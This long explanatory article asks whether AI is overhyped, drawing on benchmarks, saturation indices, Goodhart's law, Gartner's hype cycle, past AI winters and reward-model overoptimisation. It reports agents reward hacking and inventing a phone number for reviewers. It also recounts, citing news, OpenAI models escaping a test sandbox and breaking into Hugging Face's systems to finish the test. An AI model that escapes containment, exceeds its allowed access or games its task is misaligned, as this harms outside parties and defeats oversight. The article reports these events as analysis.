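# Is the AI boom a hype cycle? What test scores show about real-world capability

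## The claim that AI is overhyped, and its parts

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By early 2026, almost a billion people used general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure behind them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Much of the public case for AI rests on test results. AI systems have passed licensing exams in law and medicine and reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics reply that these results are a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work, and that the excitement about AI will fade as it has before. Some parts of their argument have much better support than others, and judging them takes some knowledge of how developers build and test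 the systems.

### Models, training and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and extends it piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Its rules aren't written by hand, but come from training, which adjusts billions of weights until the outputs improve.

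In pre-training, the first stage, developers train the network on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns patterns of language and many facts. Post-training then prepares the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour those that earn a reward. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences and sometimes comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. A task that a computer can check in this way is called a verifiable task. It can serve equally well as a training exercise or an exam question, and much of the dispute over hype comes from this double use.

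Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. These "reasoning" models made large gains in mathematics, programming and science, where a computer can often check the work. Progress elsewhere has been less even. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities "jagged" because a system that answers graduate-level science questions may still miscount the objects in a picture.

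An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The scaffold is the software that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions. An agent's score always reflects both the model and the scaffold, so a poor result may be due to either.

### Benchmarks, graders and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The grader is whatever applies the rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three kinds of grader. Code is cheap and consistent but rejects good answers that its programmer did not foresee. Human experts are the most trustworthy graders but are slow and expensive. An automated judge, which is an AI model that grades another model's work, can handle open-ended answers, but its grades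 need to be checked regularly against those given by people.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming benchmark, gives an AI agent problem reports from public software projects. For each report, the agent changes the project's code, and the grader then runs the project's tests. The attempt passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other tests have broken. Scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. The grader checks only the tests, so a change that passes is not necessarily one the project's maintainers would accept.

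A headline percentage also leaves out how reliable an agent is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. In three tries at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.25³) but only about a 42% chance of succeeding every time (0.75³). The higher figure is the relevant one for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but an airline that lets an agent rebook its passengers needs repeated success.

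Benchmarks wear out. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into an index. They took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided it by SE, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary through chance:

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

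The index, S, approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together. On a test of 400 questions, top scores ranging from 90% to 87% give an S of about 0.92, and a range from 90% to 75% gives about 0.2. By this measure, 29 of 60 well-known text benchmarks were saturated. That count depends on the researchers' choice to use the square root of each test's size, so that a few huge tests would not dominate. Other choices kept the benchmarks in much the same order but moved about four in five of them into a different band of saturation.

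Sceptics read quick saturation as a sign that developers have fitted their models to the test. But Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test was a valid measure of some task, saturation means that AI can now do the task.

### The argument in five steps

Few sceptics set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Excitement about AI rests on test scores and demonstrations.
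2. Tests differ from the real tasks they stand for.
3. Developers optimise their systems for the tests, so scores rise faster than ability.
4. Real tasks resist this kind of optimisation, and so they show the true level.
5. Expectations have outrun ability and will therefore collapse.

The opening premise is largely right about experts and companies. Benchmarks "underpin nearly all claims about advances in AI", said Andrew Bean, lead author of a study of them publicised by the Oxford Internet Institute. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, criticises companies for testing narrow skills but announcing broad ones such as "reasoning", which influences regulation and investment. The premise is less obviously right about the public. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without having seen a leaderboard, and their enthusiasm, or lack of it, has other sources.

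In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion at Princeton, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell discuss the gap between tests and real tasks. Their example is the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. A person who passes it can usually do much of the other work a lawyer does, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a language model. "A lawyer's job isn't just answering bar exam questions all day," Narayanan said, adding that courts had sanctioned many lawyers for filing briefs with citations that chatbots had invented. He attributed bad forecasts to the same mistake. Researchers see scores rise on a measure of a small part of a job, extrapolate the trend, and predict the end of the profession, as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did for radiologists in 2016.

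Fodor (2025) argues more generally in the essay *Line Goes Up?* that a task's difficulty for humans reveals little about what a machine's success on it means. Chess and automated theorem proving demand intelligence from people, yet computers mastered them without acquiring any general competence. Mitchell later gave a similar warning in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. She noted that people who write exams for humans assume the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet.

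None of this shows whether benchmarks overstate or understate AI's real ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan co-wrote, argues that they can do both. It says benchmarks overstate ability when they leave out the complications of real work, and understate it when an agent fails for incidental reasons, such as a website's check for robots, or when the testers' budget is too small to show what the agent could do. A sceptic therefore needs the third premise to get from "tests differ from real tasks" to "real ability is lower".

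That premise is an application of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. One way this happens is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of freshly generated ones, although the new questions may also have been harder. It can also happen without a leak. As Kapoor and colleagues observe, any task specified precisely enough to benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for, and developers now train models on large collections of tasks that closely resemble test questions.

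In an unusually frank comment on a blog post, a Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company has several lines of defence against contamination, but also "We do hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning that its developers work to raise those particular scores. The commenter thought some overfitting was likely. High scores reached this way could reflect broader ability or only skill at those benchmarks, just as a student who works through hundreds of past papers may learn the subject or only the examiner's habits. Only testing the models on something different can show which.

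Dean Valentine's blog post *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025) is the best-known statement of the fourth premise. Valentine described a start-up that uses AI models to look for security flaws in large bodies of code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had clearly improved the product. Later models scored higher on benchmarks, but apart from two small gains they made no significant difference to the company's internal tests or to the number of new bugs its developers found. Other founders told Valentine much the same. Valentine proposed judging future progress by long tasks such as *Claude Plays Pokémon*, in which a model tries to finish a video game and must remember what it learned half an hour earlier.

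This is good evidence of a gap in one line of work in early 2025, but the cause is unsettled. A reader in the same trade had seen the same pattern, but suspected that engineers had not yet adapted their instructions to OpenAI's newer models. Another reader pointed out that successive Claude models had improved a great deal at *Pokémon*.

Evidence from real-world use may also be open to gaming. Ruthenis (2025), who is generally sceptical, argued in *A Bear Case* that developers can make a model seem cleverer simply by giving it a more likeable personality. Kapoor and colleagues found that reward hacking, which means earning a high score without accomplishing the intended task, is common when agents work unsupervised on long real-world projects.

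ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during a security test in July 2026. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of material that would help them complete the test. The test result was worthless because the models had gone around the task, but the incident was hard to dismiss as evidence of ability because they had broken into a real company.

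The final premise is really the conclusion, and it needs support from historical precedent. Mitchell said at Princeton that the large investment and small profits of early 2025 felt like the conditions before past "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up. The consulting firm Gartner popularised a general form of this expectation, the hype cycle, in which hopes for a technology rise to a peak, collapse and partly recover.

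Leaders of AI laboratories expect nearly the opposite. Days after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* that the word refers to machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is correct about any single model, but it does not settle how much one generation of models can speed up the building of the next, which is the more plausible way for AI to improve AI.

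Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who shares the laboratories' view of progress, complained in *AI #162* that the story of AI "hitting a wall" had come into fashion "without justification several times". The complaint is fair to a point, because people can keep forecasting a collapse if they never give a date, no matter how often it fails to happen. But those failures do not prove that the next forecast will be wrong.

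### Three meanings of "overhyped"

People who call AI overhyped may mean that it lacks the capability, that it has the capability but is of little use in practice, or that it is useful but investors have paid too much for it. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

The makers of a legal AI product might advertise it as a match for a qualified lawyer because of its exam results. If the product invents citations, it lacks the advertised capability. A law firm might still save many hours by using it to translate documents, and a company that had priced it as a translation tool might make a good return.

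An experiment with Apple's App Store showed real capability but doubtful value. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it, including handling Apple's forms, a privacy policy and the review process. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, though it also made up a telephone number for the reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. Building the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. There was little demand for another simple app, and the researchers advised app stores to prepare for spam. Office software may be a more ordinary example. Mitchell had heard that when Microsoft put AI into Word, most users first tried to find out how to turn it off. That is hearsay, but it fits Narayanan's view that people misuse or ignore general-purpose models until someone builds them into a specific product.

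AI companies can be overpriced even if their technology works. A tool could save an employer $100 a month for each worker, sell for $20 and cost $30 to run. Its customers would benefit while its investors lost money. Mitchell described the AI companies of March 2025 in roughly these terms, saying their products cost more to run than users paid.

The distinction reveals a weakness in the sceptical argument. Its first four steps concern capability, but the collapse sceptics predict is usually in share prices or corporate enthusiasm. A crash would not show that the test scores had failed to reflect real capability. Data centres could also fail to recover their costs despite a run of breakthroughs.

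Each part of the claim therefore needs its own evidence. Measurement theory and benchmark audits help show whether tests represent real tasks and how much optimisation inflates the scores. Comparing the same systems on exams and in practice shows the size of the gap, at least in the fields where researchers have done so. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether real work reveals a lower level of ability: paid projects judged by professionals, measurements of how long a task agents can complete, and single achievements such as mathematical proofs, whose validity does not depend on benchmark scores. Trials of how much faster people work with AI help show its practical value, while company accounts and economic statistics bear on whether the investment will pay off. The record of earlier booms is the obvious evidence for assessing the prediction of collapse.

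## What past technology booms and the hype-cycle curve show

People who expect enthusiasm for AI to collapse usually cite the hype cycle or the AI winters as precedent. These lead to different forecasts because the hype cycle ends in recovery, while AI's own history did not for a long time.

### Gartner's curve

Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995 to help companies decide when to adopt a new technology. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes its five stages. The first is the technology trigger, a breakthrough or demonstration that attracts publicity, usually before anyone can buy a usable product. Media attention then climbs to the peak of inflated expectations, where start-ups multiply but most companies study the technology without acting on it. The first products run into trouble, bad press follows, and the technology slides into the trough of disillusionment,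 where many suppliers merge or fail. On the slope of enlightenment, better products appear and customers learn what the technology is good for. The cycle ends at the plateau of productivity, when mainstream buyers come in. Linden and Fenn said that adoption among the intended customers is often well below 5% at the start of the slope and about 30% at the start of the plateau.

The horizontal axis shows the technology's maturity. The vertical axis was "visibility" in 2003, and Gartner now says it measures expectations. Neither visibility nor expectations measures what the technology can do. Linden and Fenn expected suppliers to keep improving their products during the trough, so expectations can fall while the technology steadily improves.

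Also, the positions on a Gartner chart are expert opinions, though they look like data. The firm uses the same curve every year, and its analysts agree among themselves where each technology belongs on it. In the early stages, they rely more on the amount of hype than on maturity. The rest of the curve is an assumption about what will happen to each technology next.

The 2003 account also names types of technology that don't follow the curve. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Ghosts" work but never find enough buyers. "Phoenixes" alternate between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and Linden and Fenn gave AI as an example. With this many exceptions, it is hard to think of a technology whose history would count against the model.

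### Whether technologies follow the curve

Nearly twenty years after the curve appeared, *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) observed that researchers had had little success verifying it. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies with the firm's reports. They suggested keeping the idea that expectations may peak, fall and recover, but not necessarily Gartner's model of it.

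Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which is now commonplace; "emergent computing", which disappeared; and speech recognition, which looked nearly finished but took decades longer. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

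*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) extended Mullany's work and roughly estimated how often technologies follow the hype cycle. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again. If the other four in ten all ended in wide use, these figures imply that only about half of the technologies ever entered the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5). Cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust, while Web3 and home 3D printers went bust and have not recovered so far.

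A 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja, however, found that most of the 151 emerging technologies it covered passed through all five stages, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025). Analysts may disagree partly because they counted different things. Shi and Herniman (2023) complain in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that the model's vertical axis has no settled definition, and researchers have used patents, press coverage and web searches to measure it. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told *The Economist* that the data were "vibe-based".

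Waves of hype do happen. Alkemade and Suurs, cited by Shi and Herniman, examined several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of such waves in all three technologies they studied. It is much less certain that a peak leads to a trough, or a trough to a recovery. This is a problem both for sceptics who treat excitement as a sign of an approaching fall and for the Silicon Valley enthusiasts, described by *The Economist*, who see a slump as one more step towards success.

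### Generative AI and agents on the chart

In August 2025 Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, was already in the trough of disillusionment. Gartner had found that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI.

A year later agents were still at the peak. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports survey figures consistent with that position, with 17% of organisations having deployed agents and more than 60% expecting to do so within two years. The 2026 chart for generative AI covers 30 technologies. None had reached the plateau, according to Hwang, a *Digital Today* reporter relaying an account from The Register, but applications such as coding assistants were on the slope, and more than half of their target markets had adopted them.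 In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner expects these applications to reach the plateau soon. Under the 2003 definition, which set the threshold at 30% adoption, they would already have reached it.

Some researchers doubt that generative AI was ever in the trough. *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) examined venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. According to Esade's summary, *Has the AI hype peaked?*, venture investment in generative AI kept growing while venture funding as a whole slowed. Website traffic dipped in 2023 and then recovered, and the researchers suspect that university holidays contributed to the dip. They call the study exploratory, and one of them is affiliated with Esade, a business school. Even so, the study shows a problem with the curve's vague vertical axis, which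 doesn't specify whose expectations it tracks. Gartner's clients are companies, many of which had struggled to put generative AI into use, whereas the study looked at investors and the general public. Expectations may have been falling among companies while rising among investors and the public.

### AI's earlier collapses

AI itself has collapsed several times, for different reasons. Machine translation best fits the sceptical argument, because an early test misled people about what the technology could do. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program knew 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had picked sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 the Automatic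 Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel advising the US agencies that paid for the research, reported that people had to correct the machines' output so heavily that it cost more than ordinary human translation. American funding then largely ended. A narrower product later did well. The Canadian system Météo translated weather bulletins for more than twenty years from 1977.

Britain cut its AI funding before there was much of a product to judge. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field, and his 1973 report concluded that no part of it had had the impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps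 and a hundred billion billion after twenty, so a method that succeeds in a toy world of a few blocks may be hopeless in a real room. The demonstrations were genuine, but success at that scale was weak evidence of success at a larger one. AI researchers disputed the verdict, including in a televised debate, but the council cut support for most of the British work.

Tests are harder to blame for the collapse of the late 1980s. Expert systems were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists. One of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. In an evaluation published in 1979, outside experts who did not know which advice came from the program rated 65% of its recommendations for meningitis acceptable. The Stanford specialists in the comparison scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, partly because each consultation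 required a long session of typing answers to questions. XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check customers' orders, worked commercially and by the company's estimate saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But it had thousands of rules, and engineers had to keep rewriting them as the products changed.

Many companies that copied XCON found the upkeep too expensive. By 1987 ordinary workstations could also do the same job for less than Lisp machines, costly computers built to run the programming language that AI researchers favoured. The market for Lisp machines collapsed, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with whether AI worked. By 2003 Linden and Fenn were listing expert systems among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

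Speech recognition had already passed its test by then. In 1976 Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon University program, met a target that the US military's research agency had set in 1971 for understanding connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Harpy was slow and handled only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar, and the agency did not renew the research programme. The commercial promises came in the 1990s. Roberto Pieraccini, a speech researcher who made some of them, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that natural conversation with machines stayed "a few years away" for decades. Bill Gates, then at Microsoft, said at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. The largest business failure of the period, the bankruptcy of the Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie, followed an accounting fraud. Pieraccini writes that meeting the expectations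 took nearly thirty more years "and a completely different technology".

### Railways and the dot-com boom

Investors can also lose money on a technology that works. In the 1840s many people in Britain rushed to buy railway shares, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. According to *The Economist*, the railway companies then used the capital they had raised to connect the country from top to bottom. In the 1990s futurologists predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years. The market crashed in 2000, and 135 big internet companies failed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value and took fifteen years to regain its peak. By then telecoms firms had laid the fibre-optic cables that became the basis of today's internet.

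Railway shares were overpriced in 1845, and internet shares were overpriced in 1999, but both technologies still became widely used.

The railway and internet booms are not good evidence that AI would benefit the country in the long run even if investors lost money. People remember those technologies because they lasted, and overlook the ones that faded, such as carbon nanotubes, which *The Economist* lists among them. Railway track and buried cable also stayed useful for decades under new owners after the busts, whereas the chips that make up much of the cost of an AI data centre go out of date within a few years. The buildings and power connections would keep their value longer.

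### Forecasts about the present boom

Some forecasts about the current boom can now be checked against what happened. Those below are prominent examples, not a random sample, so counting how many were right would mean little, but the kinds of mistake are more informative.

Forecasts that AI would stall began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March of that year. In May 2024, *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (Mims, 2024) said that improvement was slowing and that there seemed to be fewer applications than people had imagined. That August, after a sharp fall in share prices, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) predicted a painful but healthy correction. *The Economist* noted that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from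 5.4% to 5.1%. In September, *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (Hiltzik, 2024) treated a one-day fall in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia as a sign that the technology was in trouble.

Mims was wrong about capability. Reasoning models arrived within months of his article, and scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising. He was also wrong about share prices, or at least far too early, since Nvidia's shares stood well above their September 2024 level a year later. The complaints about usefulness have held up better, because chatbots still make things up and companies still struggle to show returns. Another sceptic, Acemoglu (2024), was right about the market's timing when he warned in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* that the hype would "likely go on for a while".

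A second round of disappointment followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had raised expectations very high, and many users found the model only a modest improvement. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. The disappointment was reasonable as a judgement of one product, but it soon proved wrong as a forecast. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pieraccini, whose essay is largely a list of illusions about AI, still describes language models in November 2026 as "improving every month". Gartner (2026) found that by October, worries about generative AI had shifted from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid for themselves.

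Forecasts of rapid transformation have also done badly, by expecting too much too soon. In the spring of 2024 Elon Musk predicted human-level AI by 2025. By the end of that year some systems beat most people at many difficult tasks, but none could take over a typical job entirely. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Agents did start to do paid work, especially in programming, but the predicted change in output was premature for most organisations, judging by Gartner's figure of 17%.

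Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By that autumn, according to Amodei, AI was writing close to 90% of the code at Anthropic. This was not true across the software industry. His forecast was more accurate than Hinton's about radiologists, but it went wrong in the same way. Amodei judged the models' ability fairly well but assumed that everyone else would change how they worked as fast as an AI laboratory had.

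### How far the precedents apply

This history is relevant to AI only if AI resembles the earlier technologies. *Beyond the AI hype*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that it resembles none of the usual examples, because earlier machines multiplied physical strength or gave access to information, whereas AI produces its own reasoning. The analysis adds that AI can speed up its own development and that it reaches users immediately through networks and devices they already have.

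The point about development is overstated, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, though AI may well take this much further. The point about reach is stronger. The technologies in *The Economist*'s count generally had few users when opinion turned against them, and in Gartner's scheme adoption in the trough is typically below 5%. General-purpose AI had hundreds of millions of users when Gartner placed it in the trough. A six-in-ten chance of never coming back is therefore a poor estimate for chatbots and coding assistants, which would have to lose customers they already have. It is a more reasonable starting point for autonomous agents in large companies, where planned use far exceeds actual use. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

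The earlier AI winters mainly show the danger of relying on demonstrations that use material the developers chose, and of treating small-scale success as proof of large-scale success. They don't show that test results mislead in general. The Georgetown sentences made the program that translated them look better than it was, but MYCIN's advice was as good as the specialists' on the cases it was given, and it failed for reasons that no test of its medical judgement could have detected. To tell which of the two a modern benchmark resembles, we have to look at how the benchmark works.

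## Why a test score can part from the ability it stands for

Researchers cannot observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they set tasks that should require it, score the answers and treat the score as a measure of the ability. The score can be a poor measure if the tasks were a poor sample of the ability from the start, or if developers worked to raise the score until it stopped tracking the ability. Psychologists and economists studied both problems long before language models existed.

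### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, where they had no independent measure to check a test against. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks by separating the ability being studied from the task and the scoring method. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is school word problems, and an answer is marked correct only if it matches the key exactly. A model can therefore lose the mark despite reasoning well because it wrote its answer in the wrong form, or earn the mark by remembering the problem instead of working it out.

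A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated, without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. A spelling test might rank applicants for a nursing job in the same order every week and still not show who would make a good nurse. Large benchmarks tend to be reliable. On a test of 10,000 items, chance in the selection of items rarely moves a score by more than one percentage point. Readers can easily mistake this small margin for evidence that the score measures the ability accurately.

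Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and 53% with any evidence that they measure what they claim to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Many reused human exams or other existing material, which can unintentionally skew the sample of problems. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Success on them does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

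One check on a test's validity is whether it agrees more with tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed with benchmarks labelled "knowledge" about as closely as with each other. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. That score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

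Different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. The similar rankings also suggest that the scores are not accidents of each test and probably reflect something the models have in common. That could be broad ability or the amount of practice developers gave their models on exam-like questions, and correlations between tests cannot show which.

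### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A valid test can stop being valid once people start trying to raise the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Its usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

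Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms with different consequences. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form arises because every measure contains some error, so picking the highest scores also tends to favor scores that error has pushed up. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark result, that version was probably both good and lucky on the test.

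In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. If longer answers are usually better, a model trained to predict people's ratings may score answers higher just for being long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had seen language models trained against such a predictor write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

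In the causal form, someone raises the score without improving the ability. A model that knows more medicine can answer more questions on a multiple-choice exam, so models that attempt more questions tend to know more. But if developers train a model to always guess, its score rises even though it knows no more medicine than before. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this habit of guessing does harm when a doctor is relying on the answer.

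Adversarial cases involve another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite British officials in colonial India, who supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. More recently, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get material for their security test.

### How much of a high score is error

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a system's score is its true ability plus an independent error, and that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the ability to expect from a system with score s:

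E[ability | score = s] = μ_A + (s − μ_A − μ_E) × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(E))

Here μ_A and μ_E are the average ability and average error. Var(A) and Var(E) are the variances of ability and error, which measure how spread out each is. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability.

Suppose ability and test error both have an average of zero and a variance of one, so scores are measured in standard deviations of ability. A developer selects a system that scored 3. Its expected ability is 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5, half its score. With a better test, whose errors have half the standard deviation, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the expected ability for the same score rises to 2.4.

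This supports the sceptics' claim that scores rise faster than ability. In the equal-variance example, each extra point of score brings only half a point of expected ability, though the top scorer still has the highest expected ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score to match. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since nothing looks wrong until the system has left the familiar range.

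If the system that scored 3 was lucky, it will score about 1.5 on a fresh set of questions. But if it has a lasting knack for exam-style questions, it will score about 3 again, even though its ability is still 1.5. Repeating an exam can therefore reveal poor reliability, but finding poor validity takes a different kind of measurement.

The formula also depends on very large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. If the tail is long enough, optimising the score further either does nothing for the true goal, which they call the weak law, or harms it, which they call the strong law. Suppose one attempt in a thousand triggers a bug that awards full marks. The bug barely affects the average score, but if fewer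 than one attempt in a thousand earns full marks legitimately, most of the perfect scores come from the bug.

### What happens when optimisation goes too far

Gao and colleagues traced this process from start to finish in 2022, with models of the GPT-3 generation. When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually first build a reward model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise the language model for the predicted ratings. Collecting enough human ratings to study the effect would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human raters and called its ratings the "gold" score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on about 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised language models for the proxies' ratings, and tracked the gold score.

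At first both scores rose. After a certain point the proxy score went on rising while the gold score fell. One of the two ways of optimising was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement over the original model and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what that model would normally write. (Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the rate at which over-optimisation eats into it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the answers are no better than they were at the start, even though the proxy rates them far higher. For reinforcement learning the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d),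 which has the same rise and fall but bends more slowly.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data made the decline milder. Simple regressional error shrinks the gains without reversing them, so it cannot explain the decline by itself. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to the extremal form, as the answers moved away from anything the proxy had seen in training.

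Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as

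√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developers let the model move from its starting point, measured by the divergence itself (d²). Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Moving further than the data can support brings no gain and risks over-optimisation, and more data helps only slowly. In this simplified form, when data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also cite research in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where they are unsure, reduced the damage.

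A benchmark with a fixed answer key differs from a learned reward model, so we have no reason to expect its scores to follow these exact curves. But their general shape explains why we can conclude little about real ability from the fact that developers optimise for benchmarks. Optimising for the score also improves the ability at first, but later stops doing so. The score rises in both phases, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

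### Models that learn what the grader rewards

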